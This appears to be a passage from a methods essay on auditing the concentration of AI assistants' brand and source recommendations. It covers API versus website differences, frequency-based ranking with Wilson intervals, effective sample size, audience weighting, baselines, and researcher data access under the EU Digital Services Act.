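Most audits use the API because it is cheap and lets researchers keep the settings constant. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the consumer website and then, a fraction of a second after capturing the answer, to the API. On average, the websites cited in the two answers overlapped by 12.0 per cent for ChatGPT and 14.8 per cent for Gemini. Repeating a question on the consumer website gave overlaps of only 26.0 and 29.8 per cent, so much of the difference between the website and the API is ordinary variation between runs.

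Whether concentration differed between the API and the website depended on the company. The ten most common sites made up 26.4 per cent of all site appearances in Gemini's API and 18.3 per cent on its website. For ChatGPT, the figures were 18.2 and 18.8 per cent. An audit of the API would therefore have overstated Gemini's concentration and got ChatGPT's about right, though for ChatGPT it would often have found different sites from those on the website.

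Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, controlled the comparison more tightly by turning off memory, turning off search where they could, and sending paired requests within seconds of each other. Across seven systems, two runs of the same test question were both right or both wrong 96.9 per cent of the time through the API and 94.8 per cent through the website. This difference in consistency could be larger for questions without a right answer. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions brought the API's consistency closer to the website's but did not close the gap in accuracy. Outsiders therefore can't reliably rebuild the consumer product from the API.

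The difference can be much larger for particular behaviours. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o referred people to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API.

Auditors should also record the settings below for every answer.

| Setting | What can go wrong without a record |
|---|---|
| Date and model version | A sudden update looks like a gradual change in what users see |
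| Memory and login | Earlier test questions influence later answers from the same account |
| Web search | Answers from memory and answers from web pages end up in one average |
| Country and language | Local brands look like a preference of the assistant |

Assistants do not always search when search is available. GPT-5.5 searched in 98 per cent of Monaco and colleagues' requests, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 44 per cent. Even a careful auditor cannot see some settings. ChatGPT does not show logged-out users which model produced their answer, and a company may route some accounts to a different version without announcing it.

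### Rank by frequency, not position

For assistants, the direct equivalent of AlgoTransparency's list of YouTube's most recommended videos is a list of brands ranked by the share of answers that name them. The list needs many runs, because the brands named can differ a lot from one answer to the next. The table gives the average overlap between two answers to the same question.

| Test | What the researchers compared | Overlap |
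|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Products, ChatGPT | 0.18 |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Products, Gemini | 0.29 |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Products, AI Overviews | 0.42 |
| *Don't Measure Once* | Brands in three industries, four assistants | 0.33–0.48 |
| Jack and colleagues | Recommended brands, OpenAI and Anthropic models | 0.50–0.61 |
| Żatuchin | Ten chosen brands per industry, three assistants | 0.79–0.84 |

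Much of the spread probably comes from what counts as an item. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, so their concentration figures are too low. Żatuchin's figures are high partly because only ten brands per industry were eligible.

An assistant's recommendations can be concentrated even when its answers rarely match. In a test by the marketing research company SparkToro, ChatGPT and AI Overviews each returned the same list of brands less than 1 per cent of the time, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. Suppose an assistant only ever names ten brands, and each has a 70 per cent chance of appearing in any answer, independently of the others. Two answers would contain exactly the same brands only 0.4 per cent of the time, even though those ten brands would receive all the recommendations.

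The same order came up less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so a brand's position in one answer carries very little information. SparkToro calls such rankings "probably nonsense" but considers visibility over many prompts and runs useful. Position can still matter to users, especially since ChatGPT labelled a product "best" in 73 per cent of the answers in which it recommended one. Auditors can account for this by measuring how often each product is the top pick.

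A frequency also has a margin of error. If an item appears in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent runs, the Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent interval, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Suppose one shoe brand appears in 30 of 100 runs and another in 25. The confidence intervals are about 22 to 40 per cent and 18 to 34 per cent, so these runs don't establish which brand the assistant names more often. If each answer names only one brand, the audit would need about 840 runs to distinguish a gap of five percentage points from chance. Reporting the two brands as tied is more honest than ranking one above the other.

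*Don't Measure Once* recommends at least seven runs per question for brands and eight for sources, which is probably too few. Its reported margin of error for brands falls from 15.8 to 12.1 percentage points between seven and eight runs, a drop of 23 per cent. If the runs were independent, we would expect a drop of about 6 per cent. Picking seven or eight runs from the same ten without replacement would produce the larger drop. That method makes the calculated error fall to zero at ten runs, however variable the assistant is. A brand that appears in four of eight runs could have a true share anywhere from 22 to 78 per cent, by the Wilson formula.

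### More questions or more repeats?

The interval of 22 to 40 per cent assumes 100 independent runs, but repeats of one question resemble each other. If each question gets $m$ runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same question, then $n$ runs carry only as much information as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The table shows three ways to spend 100 runs if $\rho$ is 0.5 and the brand appears in 30 of them.

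| Design | Equivalent independent runs | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, once each | 100 | 22–40% |
| 25 questions, four times each | 40 | 18–45% |
| 10 questions, ten times each | 18 | 14–53% |

Adding questions is therefore usually a better use of the budget than adding repeats. Monaco and colleagues asked each question ten times but calculated their intervals correctly, by resampling whole questions together with all their answers. Żatuchin's brand shares had a correlation of 0.998 between two sets of runs, but both sets used the same questions, so the result doesn't show that different questions would produce the same shares.

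Some repeats are still necessary, because only repeats can show whether two people who ask the same question get the same answer. Calculating the Herfindahl index directly from a few runs exaggerates concentration, because it compares each run with itself. If the true index is 0.20, five runs that each return one item will give 0.36 on average. Counting matches only between different runs removes this error.

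### Weighting by audience

To estimate what the public sees, auditors have to weight each assistant by its share of users. If assistant $a$ has a share $w_a$ of users and gives answer X with probability $q_a$, the share of users who see X is

$$E_X = \sum_a w_a q_a$$

If an assistant with 80 per cent of users gives answer X 90 per cent of the time, and another with 20 per cent of users gives it 10 per cent of the time, 74 per cent of users see X. A plain average of the two rates is 50 per cent, which would make the public look evenly divided. If the smaller assistant stopped giving X, the share of users who see it would fall only to 72 per cent, whereas if the larger one gave X half the time, the share would fall to 42 per cent.

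The same calculation applies within one product, because free and paying users may get different models. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested ChatGPT only without logging in, and Wang, Baumann and their co-authors used one subscription plan per company, so neither result can represent all users. The weights should also depend on the topic, since an assistant popular with programmers may have few users who ask about shoes.

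### When is agreement desirable?

A concentration score can't tell us whether an assistant is too concentrated. That requires a baseline, and the right one depends on the question.

| Question | Is agreement desirable? | Useful baseline |
|---|---|---|
| At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | Yes | The correct answer |
| Which laptop has the longest battery life? | Mostly | Independent tests |
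| Should the country tax wealth? | Doubtful | The range of positions people defend |
| What should I read on holiday? | Rarely | Choices of people with similar tastes |

Auditors should choose the baseline before they see the results, or they could pick whichever one makes the assistant look worst.

Shopping questions are difficult because a brand's popularity may reflect its quality. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, examined when popularity is a reliable guide. In their simulated market, each item has a fixed quality between 0 and 1. With probability $\beta$, a customer chooses by popularity, picking the item ranked $r$ with probability proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. Otherwise, the customer picks an item with probability proportional to its quality. When $\alpha$ is higher, customers who choose by popularity concentrate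 more on the few most popular items.

If everyone chooses by quality, the chosen items have an average quality of about 0.67. If everyone follows popularity, the average is 0.50, no better than picking at random. The best results come when $\alpha$ is 1 and about 40 per cent of choices follow popularity, with the rest based on quality. More people then find good items by following others who chose on merit. When $\alpha$ is 2, the market settles too early on items that were lucky at the start.

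These values can't serve as targets for an assistant, because the market is imaginary and all its customers agree on what is good. The model can still help judge an assistant's favourites, since it suggests that popularity is informative only if enough people chose for themselves. Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which better items become more popular if users make a small effort to compare some of the items. People who simply buy what an assistant suggests don't make that effort.

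An experiment can partly separate the effect of a brand's name on its ranking from the effect of its merits. Monaco and colleagues gave models five product pages to rank. When they replaced the real names on one page with invented ones and kept the facts the same, the page dropped in the ranking. Their baseline is that pages with equal content deserve equal rank, which is stricter than most shoppers would want. A familiar name can carry information that the page omits, such as whether the company honours its guarantees.

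### What researchers can obtain by law

Outsiders can't observe how often people ask each question, which users get which model, what memory adds to a request or what people do after reading an answer. A company could share much of this without releasing anyone's conversations. To measure concentration in running shoe recommendations, for example, researchers would need to know how many people asked and how often each brand appeared in the answers, with separate counts for each model and for answers with and without search.

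Researchers in the European Union may soon be able to request such data. The Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that the European Commission placed ChatGPT among these search engines at the end of August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot under the Act's strictest rules. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that the Act has no separate category for large AI services.

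*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways for researchers to get data, both available for ChatGPT from January 2027. Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface, and researchers at non-profit organisations can use it without vetting. It will probably help little here, because an assistant's answer normally appears only to the person who asked. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request other data to study "systemic risks" in the EU. AlgorithmWatch is already using it to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites.

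The Act lists harm to media pluralism as a systemic risk, so a study of news sources should qualify for data access more easily than a study of running shoes. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, access comes with safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets. These might prevent researchers from seeing the hidden instructions and ranking methods.

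It is unclear whether the designation covers answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the retrieval function but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If Stan's reading prevails, researchers could request data on the sources ChatGPT cites but perhaps not on what it recommends from memory. That would leave a large gap, because Monaco and colleagues found that the models already favoured popular brands when search was off.
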